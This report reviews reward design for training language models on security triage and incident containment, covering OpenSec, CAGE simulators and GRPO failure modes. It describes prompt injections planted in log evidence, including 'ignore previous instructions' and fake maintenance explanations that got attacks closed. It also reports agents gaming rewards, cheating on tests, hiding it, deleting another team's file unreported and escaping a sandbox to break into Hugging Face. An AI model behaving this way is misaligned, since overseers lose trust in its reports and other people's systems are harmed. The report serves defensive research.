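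| Judge | Mean agreement with itself | Typical variation in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.434 | 0.295 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.670 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.678 | 0.165 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.918 | 0.053 |

The researchers chose Gemma for this reason, but even its small variation matters when two questions have similar scores. Questions A and B differ by only 0.067, so if the judge's errors were independent and roughly normal, Gemma would put them in the wrong order about 19% of the time and Nemotron about 44%. GRPO can magnify such errors because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. When eight questions deserve nearly the same score, small random differences produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

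A consistent judge can still make the same mistakes every time, and the study did not compare any judge's matches with a person's. It also did not measure how well the three rankers agreed with one another. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked 99 lists 20 times each, with the findings in a different starting order each time, its agreement with itself averaged 0.692, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Rewarding a fall in uncertainty

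A different approach scores a question by how much its answer helps. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play 20 Questions, where a player identifies a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right word:

**step reward = log(probability after the answer / probability before it)**

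If the door log raised a model's probability of "attack" from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward would be log 3, or 1.10. A later search that raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.63 would earn 0.05. The researchers replaced negative values with zero and added a tenth of the result to the reward for winning.

The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% when it trained on the final result and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. It also did better than the outcome-trained model on tasks absent from training, including a murder mystery and simulated customer service. But training collapsed when the step reward had at least half the weight of the final result. Replacing negative values with zero made training more stable, but it also lets a model earn reward for no overall progress. If the model's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and then recovers, it earns 0.69.

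None of this evidence comes from security, and the method needs a known answer for every training case. If an analyst's verdict is wrong, the method rewards searches that lead the model towards the mistake. A two-way verdict also limits the reward that further searches can earn. A model that already gives "attack" a probability of 0.9 can gain only about 0.11, however much the searches reveal. A question with many possible answers, such as which accounts the attacker used, would suit the method better.

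The probability may be unreliable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit to steps, concludes that the main limitation of such rewards is that they need a trustworthy estimate at every turn. *CIGPO* (2026) takes the estimate from a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training cannot raise its reward just by becoming more confident.

Some useful searches also change no probabilities at first. An analyst may learn nothing about the clerk's login from finding the false page's address, but needs that address to search the web filter. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) therefore adds an estimate of what a question makes possible later, and caps the immediate gain so one lucky question does not dominate. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) combines the expected gain from the current question with the outcome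 over three turns.

### Expected information and knowing when to stop

Expected information gain is the average fall in uncertainty over all the answers a query might return. Suppose four explanations for an alert are equally likely, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. A query that separates them into two pairs always gains 1 bit. A query that only confirms or excludes one explanation gains 0.81 bits on average. If the first query takes three units of time and the second takes one, the second gains more information per unit of time.

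*HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) used this calculation to choose queries for alert triage, but not to train a model. A controlling program chose each query, and a language model could propose queries or give a verdict. In the simulated setting, each alert had one of eight hidden causes, and the model could make ten kinds of query. A verdict counted only if it was correct and cited an observation that pointed to that cause alone.

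Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on at most 12.5% of cases when it chose its own queries, but on all of them with the controlling program. Choosing queries by expected gain beat choosing at random by 26 to 35 percentage points on the four models that reached verdicts. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, requested another query in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when the evidence was overwhelming, so better queries could not help. When the program could end the investigation once the evidence was strong enough, Llama's success rate rose from 0 to 91.7%. A reward that covers only the choice of queries would not correct this failure to stop.

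The calculation was unusually easy because the setting supplied a list of possible causes and turned every query result into a simple category. The program succeeded on 91.7% of cases without any language model. It also needed estimates of how likely each result was under each cause. Counts from earlier simulated cases worked well, but success fell to between 6.9% and 37.5% when the language models estimated these probabilities. A SOC could count results in its resolved cases, although errors in those cases would affect the estimates.

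Liu and Wang looked for real or recorded data to repeat the test on, but none of the three public datasets they examined was suitable. In ExCyTIn-Bench, 54.8% of the training questions name the alert that contains the answer. In GUIDE, knowing which organisation an incident came from removes about two-thirds of the uncertainty about its grade. Neither dataset can show whether a model chose its queries well.

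### Checking the cited evidence

Log entries have identifiers, so a verifier can check exactly which ones a model cites. Canale used such a check in a triage reward that penalised citing events absent from the evidence and gave a bonus for citing events that belonged to the attack.

The clearest test of this idea is in *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to judge whether a function in a program was vulnerable. The model could query a graph of the whole program, in which every element has a number, and had to cite the elements that supported its verdict. The reward gave 60% of its weight to the verdict, 20% to the type of weakness and 20% to the overlap, measured by F1, between the cited elements and a reference set.

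The researchers tested each model on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and counted a pair only if the model judged both correctly:

| Training | Pairs correct | Queries per function |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a stronger model | 26.4% | 7.6 |
| Plus reward for the verdict | 27.7% | 5.6 |
| Plus reward for the type of weakness | 28.9% | 4.6 |
| Plus reward for the cited evidence | 37.8% | 4.3 |

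The evidence reward produced the largest gain, and the model made fewer queries. But the reference evidence came from Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers kept its citations only if its verdict was right and the cited elements lay close to the function. These checks do not prove that the cited elements justified the verdict. The verifier therefore measures precisely how closely the trained model's evidence matches that of another model. For a staged attack, a developer could use the attack's own log entries as the reference instead.

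Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. The model never made a query, so GRPO had no successful queries to reinforce.

A model can cite a genuine log entry without using it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding agents for correct answers and correctly formatted searches of the web and other sources taught them to make searches whose results did not affect their reasoning. The researchers required the model to say after each search whether the results helped, and to cite them if they did. They then altered the cited text and rewarded the model for changing its judgement to match. In the phishing incident, a developer could change the door log to show that the clerk was abroad. A model that had used the log should then become less sure that the login was an attack.

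### Making step rewards depend on the verdict

Scoring only the outcome is simpler and avoids deciding in advance which steps are useful, but experiments by Auzina and colleagues and by Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less from it. Wu and colleagues compromise by giving partial credit for intermediate findings only when the final answer is wrong.

Rewarding steps regardless of the outcome can encourage models to add needless steps. In mathematics, *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models broke simple operations into many trivial steps when part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to use tools when judging long pieces of work, rewards tool use only if the final judgement is right. The models searched too much without this condition, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded.

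The same condition would close part of the loophole in *I²C-GRPO*. DARPA 2000 has attack labels, so a program could withhold credit for findings whenever the model gives a wrong verdict, with almost no extra work. It could not apply the condition to credit for a question without continuing the investigation to a verdict, which the ranked lists were designed to avoid.

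## How should a reward score containment actions?

Containment changes the network itself, so a verifier can ignore what a model writes and examine what it did. A report on the phishing incident, by contrast, can recommend ten password resets that nobody carries out. Training needs thousands of attempts, many from the same starting point, and no company would offer its working network for that. Researchers therefore use simulated networks. A program can restart these after each attempt, and it keeps a complete record of which machines and accounts the attacker controls.

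### An intruder who keeps moving

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) introduces a simulator of this kind for language models. The attacker passes through five stages in a fixed order: sending a phishing email, signing in with a stolen password, moving to another machine, opening data, and trying to send it out of the company. A language model plays the attacker but can choose only actions that fit the current stage. The simulator can also replay the attacker's earlier choices so that different defenders face the same attack.

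In each of its 15 steps, the defending model can search the logs, read an email or an alert, isolate a machine from the network, block an internet domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report. Every scenario contains prompt injections, which are text planted in the evidence to steer the model. Some are crude commands to ignore its instructions, while subtler ones imitate a security advisory or a log entry.

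A program calculates the reward from four parts, without a model judge:

- **Identification:** +1 for each detail of the attack that the model gets right, and −0.5 for each it leaves unknown.
- **Containment:** +1 for each correct action and −0.5 for each wrong one. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, gives the limit on the penalty as −1 for each type of action.
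- **Planted text:** −2 each time the model has read planted text and then uses a name or address that appeared only there.
- **Time:** −0.1 for each step.

A model that writes "this machine should be isolated" without isolating it earns no containment credit. The rule on planted text is cruder. Barnes defines it to cover every use of a tool, so a model that searched the logs to check a planted claim would apparently lose two points as well.

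### Isolating every machine

Suppose the intruder in the phishing incident controls four of the accounts department's nine machines. The right response is to isolate those four and block the phishing page's domain. Suppose also that two models identify the attack equally well, so we can leave out that part of the reward.

| | Isolates everything | Investigates first |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and reading | 2 steps | 10 steps |
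| Correct containment | 4 machines and the domain: +5 | 3 machines and the domain: +4 |
| Wrong containment | 5 machines: −2.5, limited to −1 | None |
| All steps, including the report | 13: −1.3 | 15: −1.5 |
| Total | **2.7** | **2.5** |

The first model cut off five healthy machines after reading one alert and one email. It wins because the penalty is capped. Without the cap, it would score 1.2. A model that isolated exactly the right four machines after nine searches would score 3.5, so a perfect attempt still earns the most. But GRPO compares only attempts within the same group, and a group from a weak model may contain no perfect one.

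The same prices determine how sure a model should be before it isolates a machine. If the probability that the machine is infected is p, then:

**expected reward = p − 0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.1**

This is positive when p is above 40%, so the reward favours isolating some machines that are probably healthy. After two wrong isolations, the penalty reaches its limit. The only loss from another mistake is then the step, so the threshold falls to 10%.

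A model that misses a machine loses the credit for containing it but receives no further penalty. Barnes chose this because a penalty for missed containment would favour models that isolate everything. Barnes also acknowledges that such models can score well and that the total reward is not enough to decide whether a model is fit for use.

### GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Barnes tested four models on 40 episodes each. The last column gives the share of containment actions that the model took after looking up trusted evidence about the target.

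| Model | Average reward | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with wrong containment | Evidence checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

GPT-5.2 earned a higher reward than Sonnet 4.5 although it took a wrong containment action in nearly twice as many episodes. It first acted at step 4.1 on average, compared with step 10.6 for Sonnet. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of episodes, but most of its actions were correct, with about 0.43 wrong actions for every correct one.

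Sonnet's lower error rate comes largely from doing nothing, although Barnes's post *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) describes the model as partly calibrated. Sonnet contained something in 25 episodes and made at least one mistake in 18 of them (72%). DeepSeek made mistakes in 70% of the episodes in which it contained something. Sonnet contained nothing in its other 15 episodes, and Barnes reports that the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all of them. Despite its longer investigations, Sonnet rarely checked the evidence on a machine or account before acting on it, about as rarely as GPT-5.2.

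The post adds four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which took a wrong action in 97.5% of episodes. It acted on the subtler planted text in 45%, compared with 15–25% for the four models in the table. All eight models date from February 2026 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about models available at the end of the year. Every episode involves a real incident, so OpenSec does not test whether a model can leave a healthy network alone.

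### A small training run

Barnes also trained Qwen3-4B on the reward, using a variant of GRPO that normalises each of the four parts separately before adding them, which keeps a part with large values from outweighing the others. The trained model took some containment action in 75% of episodes, a correct one in 47.5% and a wrong one in 70%. It acted on planted text in 37.5% of episodes and submitted a report in only 25%.

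The trained model acted more often and less accurately than Sonnet 4.5. The post attributes this to the reward, under which a model that acts often receives only limited penalties and still gets credit for correct actions. That explanation fits the worked example, but the paper gives no figures for Qwen before training, so the experiment cannot show what training changed.

Barnes suggests three repairs: first teaching the model to imitate successful episodes, then rewarding it for checking evidence before it acts, and penalising missed containment once it chooses targets well. The model could exploit the reward for checking evidence if one broad log search that mentions every machine counts as checking them all.

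### Charging for every step of an intrusion

OpenSec's reward compares the model's actions with a list of correct ones and ignores how far the attacker got. A model that isolates the right machine at step 14, after the attacker has stolen the data, gets the same containment credit as one that does so at step 4. Older simulators instead penalize the defender for as long as the attacker controls a machine.

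The best known is CybORG, the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first three. In two of them, a single defender protects a small company network, and in the other, several defenders protect a network of drones. Competitors mostly trained small neural networks that choose from a fixed menu of actions, not language models that write commands. The second challenge has 13 machines and 145 possible actions.

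*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the main penalties in that challenge. The defender loses 0.1 points per step for an employee's compromised machine and 1 point per step for a compromised office server or operational server. It loses 10 points per step while the operational server is disrupted. Restoring a machine to a clean state carries a 1-point penalty, the same as leaving an employee's machine compromised for ten steps.

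A competition winner described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against an attacker that takes the shortest route to the operational server. The paper concludes that, on average, the attacker never compromises that server. But a low average loss can hide rare, severe failures. If the attacker disrupted the server for ten steps in one episode out of 20, the average loss would rise by only five points.

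The fourth challenge added simulated employees, who work, use services and occasionally fall for phishing. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the reward function penalises the defenders when those employees can't use what they need. Isolating everything therefore incurs a penalty even if it stops the attacker.

A reward based on the state of the network can still penalise requests that have no effect on it. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the fourth challenge in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and found that the simulator deducts one point for every restoration a defender requests, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. It deducts the point even when the defender is busy with an earlier action and the simulator discards the request. H-MARL, one of the two defenders that researchers usually compare against, normally checks whether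 it is busy. Switching off that check lowered its score by 146 points per episode, more than its usual loss of about 136, although the simulator carried out exactly the same actions.

The penalty for restoring machines also makes up 41.4% of the loss of the other reference defender, KEEP, and about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders. A penalty is reasonable because restoring a machine interrupts someone's work, but it means that most of the gap doesn't reflect how well each defender resists attackers.

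### Rewarding the goal alone

All these penalties make a dense reward, which scores the defender at nearly every step for many different things. A sparse reward gives a score only when a particular goal is met or missed. Bates and colleagues compared the two in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator in which they arranged 2 to 50 machines in a line, and in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge. They trained 25 defenders for each reward and setting, then tested each defender on 1,000 episodes.

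The defenders' own rewards could not serve as a common measure, so the researchers counted compromised machines. For each step, they used the higher of two counts, one taken during the step and one at its end, because a defender could otherwise hide an intrusion by cleaning it up before the step finished. Lower figures in the table are better.

| Reward during training | Yawning Titan: compromised machines | MiniCAGE: compromised machines | MiniCAGE: average in the worst 5% | MiniCAGE: server disruptions per episode |
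|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 if the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse: the same, and −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Sparse: only −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Dense, with prices for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

In Yawning Titan, rewarding a clean network worked far better than the dense reward. Penalising only the worst outcome worked badly, because as a defender improves, it meets that outcome less often and has less to learn from.

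The MiniCAGE results do not support the paper's general claim that sparse rewards produce safer defenders. Compared with the dense reward, the two better sparse rewards slightly reduced the average number of compromised machines, but their worst episodes were worse and the attacker disrupted the operational server more often. Defenders trained on +1 for a safe network mostly confined the attacker to employees' machines, while those trained on the dense reward concentrated on restoring the office servers. Under the dense reward, the attacker gained privileged access to the operational server about eight times per episode, compared with 0.33 times under the +1 reward, but almost never disrupted it. A company that cares most about keeping that server running might therefore prefer defenders trained on the dense reward.

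A reward for the goal alone also puts no penalty on any action. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the defenders trained on either of the two better sparse rewards restored a machine on all 100 steps. In MiniCAGE, the defenders trained on +1 for a safe network made 66 restorations per 100 steps, compared with 86 for those trained on the dense reward, but even 66 would mean constant interruptions in a real office.

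Bates and colleagues note that the sparse rewards worked partly because each episode began with a clean or nearly clean network, so defenders earned the reward early and often. But an incident team starts after the break-in. With a sparse reward, a model handling the phishing incident would earn nothing until it had secured all ten accounts, so it would probably need partial credit for each one.

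### Downtime, damage and delay

A single penalty for every wrong isolation doesn't account for what the machine does. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that an intruder controls a machine, and a ten-minute search would show whether one does. An intruder does €5,000 of damage an hour, and a wrongly isolated machine stays offline for two hours.

| | Web-shop server | Employee's laptop |
|---|---|---|
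| Cost of downtime per hour | €2,000 | €40 |
| Expected cost of isolating now | 0.7 × 2 × €2,000 = €2,800 | 0.7 × 2 × €40 = €56 |
| Expected cost of searching first | 0.3 × €5,000 / 6 = €250 | €250 |

The model should search before isolating the server but isolate the laptop at once. OpenSec's penalty would be 0.5 for either mistake. Penalizing each minute of downtime and each minute of the intruder's presence also accounts for delay, because waiting incurs a large penalty while an intruder is active and a small one after the team has shut the intruder out. OpenSec's penalty of 0.1 per step is the same in both cases.

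Canale measured the trade-off in the simulated company by giving a language model's verdicts to a program that carried out the response. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 of 73 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes. When the model could isolate accounts and machines by itself, the median delay fell to 8.9 minutes and daily reviews fell from 76 to 6. But only 17 attacks were contained, because the model had dismissed others as harmless. The model also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer's work during an outage. A reward based only on speed and wrongful isolations would miss the largest drawback, the 15 attacks that only human review contained.

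### Who sets the prices?

Simulator developers have usually chosen the penalty for each action themselves. Yawning Titan's standard reward subtracts 10 for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a decoy machine and 1 for restoring a machine. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values.

A developer can't know what an hour without the web shop costs a particular company, but the shop's manager can estimate it, and the security team can estimate the damage an intruder would do. Both estimates will be rough, so the developer should test whether the model's decisions change when these costs double or halve. The developer could also state the costs in the task description and vary them between episodes, so that one model learns to defend both an office and a factory.

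Some actions call for a fixed limit instead of a penalty in the reward. A wrong shutdown in a chemical plant could injure people, and a model trained to minimise its average penalty might still take that risk occasionally. According to *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the NIST guide for industrial control systems restricts automated containment to actions that the operators have vetted. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) combines the two approaches for security operations centers. Its reward penalises disruption to the business and subtracts a small amount for each investigative action, while the system must pass highly uncertain decisions to a person.

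### Training the attacker as well

A defender that practises against one scripted attacker may learn to counter only that attacker. Rice and colleagues tested both reference defenders against an attacker that takes control of machines faster and spends more of its time on disruption. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. The new attacker does more damage with each machine it controls, so some of this increase was probably unavoidable, and the figures do not show how much better a more adaptable defender would have done.

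One remedy is to train both sides together, so that each improvement in the defence gives the attacker a new problem to solve. *GPT-Red* (2026) does this for prompt injection, training one model to write attacks and a varied group of models to resist them. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and a defender earns one for completing its original task. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had practised on. This supports training against varied opponents, although the evidence is only about attackers.

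Joint training needs a safeguard against a defender that blocks everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains chat models, lowers the defender's reward on hostile requests as the attack succeeds. It rewards the defender for being helpful on ordinary requests, so a defender that refuses everything scores poorly on those. The equivalent for containment would be to mix in episodes with no attack, where every isolation lowers the reward. Both papers study attacks on language models, so the method could directly help with the planted text in OpenSec, but neither paper shows that it teaches a model which machines to isolate.

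### From the simulator to a live network

Simulators leave out much of what makes containment difficult. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG lacks some of the actions available to human defenders. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review, found that Yawning Titan's actions do not correspond to realistic ones. OpenSec runs no real malware, and its attacker follows one common route. In a real network, isolating a sign-in server could lock out the people responding to the attack, but a simulator includes that effect only if its developer thought to add it.

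Simulated attackers also tend to take turns with the defender. When Bates and colleagues made the order of moves unpredictable in Yawning Titan, so that the attacker sometimes acted twice in a row, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.90 to 4.50 with the best sparse reward and from 5.65 to 13.24 with the dense reward that included penalties for actions.

CybORG's developers have a version that runs on real machines in the cloud and can test defenders trained in the simulator, but the review lists it as closed source. *SENTINEL-RL* describes a check that needs fewer resources. It tries each proposed action on a simplified copy of the company's network and looks for knock-on failures before carrying it out. The copy must include the connections that matter, and keeping it up to date takes work.

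The reward is also hard to carry over to a live network, where no program has a list of the machines an intruder controls. A team can still measure downtime and correct its estimate of the damage when it later discovers an intrusion. Many companies already use fixed rules to isolate machines without human approval, but Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy by reinforcement learning.

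## What goes wrong when a model is trained on these rewards?

A reward that a program can check perfectly can still train a model to dismiss attacks. Canale found this after training a small language model to triage alerts from the simulated company, where the simulator's records give the right answer for every alert.

### Six training runs on a checkable reward

Canale collected 1,208 alerts from ten simulated companies and trained Qwen3-4B in two stages. The model first imitated correct answers for one epoch, a single pass through the data. It then trained with GRPO, making eight attempts at each of 320 alerts. It could answer "benign", which closes the alert, or "malicious" or "needs review", which both leave it for an analyst. The verdicts earned these rewards:

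| Verdict | Alert from an attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

The model could also gain up to 0.5 for citing events that belonged to the attack and lose up to 1 for citing events that were not in the evidence. The scoring did not use a model judge.

The reward worked when training covered every attack type. On alerts from three new simulated companies, the untrained model wrongly closed 84.4% of the attack alerts. Imitation reduced this to 26.9% and GRPO to 15.6%, though the GRPO result comes from a single run. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, wrongly closed 45.2% of the same alerts.

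Canale then repeated the training without ten of the 26 attack types. Four of those ten produce alerts that reach the triage model, and they provided 83 alerts for testing. All six GRPO runs started from the model trained for one epoch to imitate answers.

| Training | Held-out attack alerts closed (of 83) | Familiar attack alerts closed (of 170) | False alarms closed (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
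| Imitation, one epoch | 36.1% | 10.6% | 89.3% |
| Imitation, two epochs | 13.3% | 2.4% | 88.7% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 85.5% | 33.5% | 98.7% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 56.6% | 14.1% | 95.0% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 67.5% | 17.1% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 71.1% | 17.1% | 95.0% |
| Run 2 with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack | 43.4% | 13.5% | 96.2% |
| Run 3 with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack | 69.9% | 17.6% | 96.2% |

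Every GRPO run closed more alerts of all three kinds than its starting model. After a second epoch of imitation, the model closed fewer attacks than after the first, and almost as many false alarms.

The held-out figures depend heavily on one attack type, the misuse of emergency access, which produced 56 of the 83 alerts. The one-epoch model closed 25 of those 56. Run 1 closed at least 15 of the other 27 alerts, while the one-epoch model closed 5, so the problem was not confined to emergency access. The increase on familiar attacks also suggests this.

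The reward for citing evidence did not prevent these mistakes. On the held-out attacks, nearly all the events that the run 1 model cited belonged to the attack, yet it wrongly closed 85.5% of the alerts.

### Why closing pays below a 40% chance of attack

The table of rewards suggests an explanation. If an alert has probability p of coming from an attack, then, leaving citations aside, the expected rewards are:

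- **benign:** (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- **needs review:** 0.5p
- **malicious:** p − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it has an expected reward of 1 − 2p and review has 0.5p, so closing has the higher expected reward when p is below 0.4. "Malicious" has a higher expected reward than review when p is above 0.5. "Needs review" is therefore the best answer only when the chance of an attack is between 40% and 50%. At a 30% chance of an attack, the average reward is 0.4 for closing and 0.15 for review, although few security teams would want a program to close that alert. CrowdStrike's analysts wanted 98% of automatically closed detections to be benign.

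With a penalty of c for closing an attack, closing pays when:

**p < 1 / (c + 1.5)**

A penalty of 5 lowers the threshold from 40% to about 15%. To lower it to 2%, the penalty would have to be 48.5.

The threshold matters even more where attacks are rare. If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, the evidence must be about 670 times as likely under an attack as under harmless activity before p reaches 40%. A model that maximised this reward in such a SOC would close nearly every alert.

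Canale presents the incentive as a hypothesis, because nobody can read the model's estimate of the chance of an attack. The model learned to state a confidence of 0.9 every time, because all the answers it imitated did. The results also fit the hypothesis imperfectly. Run 1 closed 39 more familiar attack alerts than its starting point did, but only 15 more false alarms. If the model had closed alerts only when the chance of an attack was really below 40%, most of the additional closures would have been false alarms. Either its implicit estimates were badly wrong, or something else also pushed it towards closing alerts.

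Another possibility is that GRPO moves the model's rate of closing towards a particular value. The rate fell from 27% to 16% in the experiment with all attack types. In the other experiment, it rose from 11% to between 14% and 34% on familiar attacks. Canale notes that the runs do not establish this either.

### How GRPO cancels a larger penalty

The five-fold penalty reduced closures of held-out attacks from 56.6% to 43.4% in one pair of runs, but closures rose from 67.5% to 69.9% in the other. GRPO's formula partly explains these mixed results.

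Suppose that, in eight attempts at an attack alert, the model closes it once and sends it for review seven times. With the original penalty, the rewards are −1 and seven times 0.5. The mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.50, so the closure's advantage is −2.65 and each review's is +0.38. With a penalty of 5, the mean is −0.19 and the standard deviation 1.82. The closure's advantage is (−5 + 0.19) / 1.82, which is again −2.65. Both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation have grown by the same factor. (Canale gives −2.47, using a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

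The penalty has some effect when a group contains all three verdicts. For one closure, one "malicious" and six reviews, the advantages are:

| Verdict | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | −2.52 | −2.64 |
| Malicious | +1.15 | +0.61 |
| Needs review | +0.23 | +0.34 |

The closure's advantage hardly changes. The main effect is to halve the advantage of the correct verdict, "malicious".

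The same division by the standard deviation affects the balance between attacks and false alarms. If the alert in the first example had been a false alarm, the single closure would have had an advantage of +2.65, compared with −2.65 for an attack. If the model cannot distinguish certain attacks from certain false alarms, and its attempts contain only closures and reviews, the updates for and against closing are equally strong. Training then favours closing if fewer than half of these alerts are attacks, however large the penalty for closing an attack. Without the division, the larger penalty would count in full.

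Each run also involved very little learning. After the imitation stage, the model usually got the same reward on all eight attempts, so only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of attempts produced any update. A few alerts therefore determined each result, which may be why the runs differ so much.

GRPO does not always have this effect on triage. It improved accuracy at CrowdStrike, where the model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with the analyst, so "benign" had the higher expected reward whenever p was below 50%. A separate confidence model with its own thresholds decided which alerts to close, which lets a team change how cautious the system is without retraining the triage model.

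A reward with the wrong trade-off can also teach a model to act too much. In OpenSec, for example, a model can score well by isolating nearly every machine. Even after the trade-off is corrected, a model can still earn reward in other ways without doing the work.

### Shortcuts in the data

Ghifiardi and Rachman found that one field in their telecommunications company's alerts, the category the monitoring software assigned, predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly. Ranking alerts by this field alone gave an AUC of 0.995, where 1 is perfect. A model rewarded for matching the verdicts could earn almost the full reward by reading only the category.

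The field may be a legitimate clue, since the software is supposed to recognise threats. But Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that the vendor or the company may have adjusted the categories to fit earlier verdicts, in which case a model that followed them would mostly repeat the analysts' old habits. The strength of the shortcut is uncertain, because a simple statistical model using the same field and six others reached an AUC of only 0.798, which is hard to reconcile with 0.995. CrowdStrike's search for a prompt produced a similar shortcut, a set of rigid numerical rules.

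A model may learn a shortcut that works in testing but fails later. Canale trained classifiers to recognise malicious programs from their files. One wrongly flagged only 0.09% of harmless Windows programs made with familiar development tools, but 29.9% of those made with tools it had not seen, because it had partly learned to recognise the tools. In the Mac training data, 65% of malicious programs but no harmless ones were "universal" files, which run on two kinds of processor. A classifier that used this difference had an AUC of 0.999 on its validation data. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of malicious programs were universal, and the AUC fell to 0.54, barely above chance.

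These classifiers learned from labels, not by reinforcement learning. A verifier that checks only the label would reward the same shortcuts.

### Persuading a model judge

If a model judge decides the reward, the model in training can learn to give answers that the judge scores highly even if they are wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models on rubrics, and the models gave answers that were more complete but less accurate and much longer.

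Canale's tests of prompt injection show how little feedback this kind of learning needs, although the target was a triage model, not a judge. A second model played the attacker. It wrote text into fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's name or the stated reason for a request, received only the triage model's verdict, and tried again. As the triage model, Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any added text. It closed 22% of the others after the attacker's first attempt and 56% within eight attempts.

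Fixed commands such as "ignore previous instructions" almost never worked. Successful text gave a plausible explanation for the activity, such as approved maintenance with a ticket number. This worked less often on Gemini 4, which closed 17% of the remaining attacks after one attempt and no more after four.

A model trained against a judge gets thousands of attempts, so it will probably find persuasive but false explanations if the judge rewards them. Looking up the facts is a better check, for example whether a maintenance ticket cited in the explanation exists and covers the machine in question.

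### Agents that cheat

An agent with tools may go further and interfere with the test itself. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the version Canale used for triage. This does not mean that Hydrogen cheats at triage, where it has no tools and no scorer to interfere with.

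*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one failure it describes, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. A containment reward that measures only the attacker's access has the same weakness, because it does not penalise damage to other people's work.

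Cheating is also common on security tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive tasks and had each of the 1,518 attempts audited. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files. If a developer rewarded every pass, more than a third of the rewarded attempts would reinforce cheating.

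A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on security tasks cheated and that most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

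Cheating can also cause harm outside the test. InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents looking for the answers to a security test escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of finished models, often on tasks with published solutions. A private defensive environment without internet access would offer fewer opportunities to cheat, but developers would still need to keep the model from reaching any attack labels left in the database it searches or verifier files left on the same machine.

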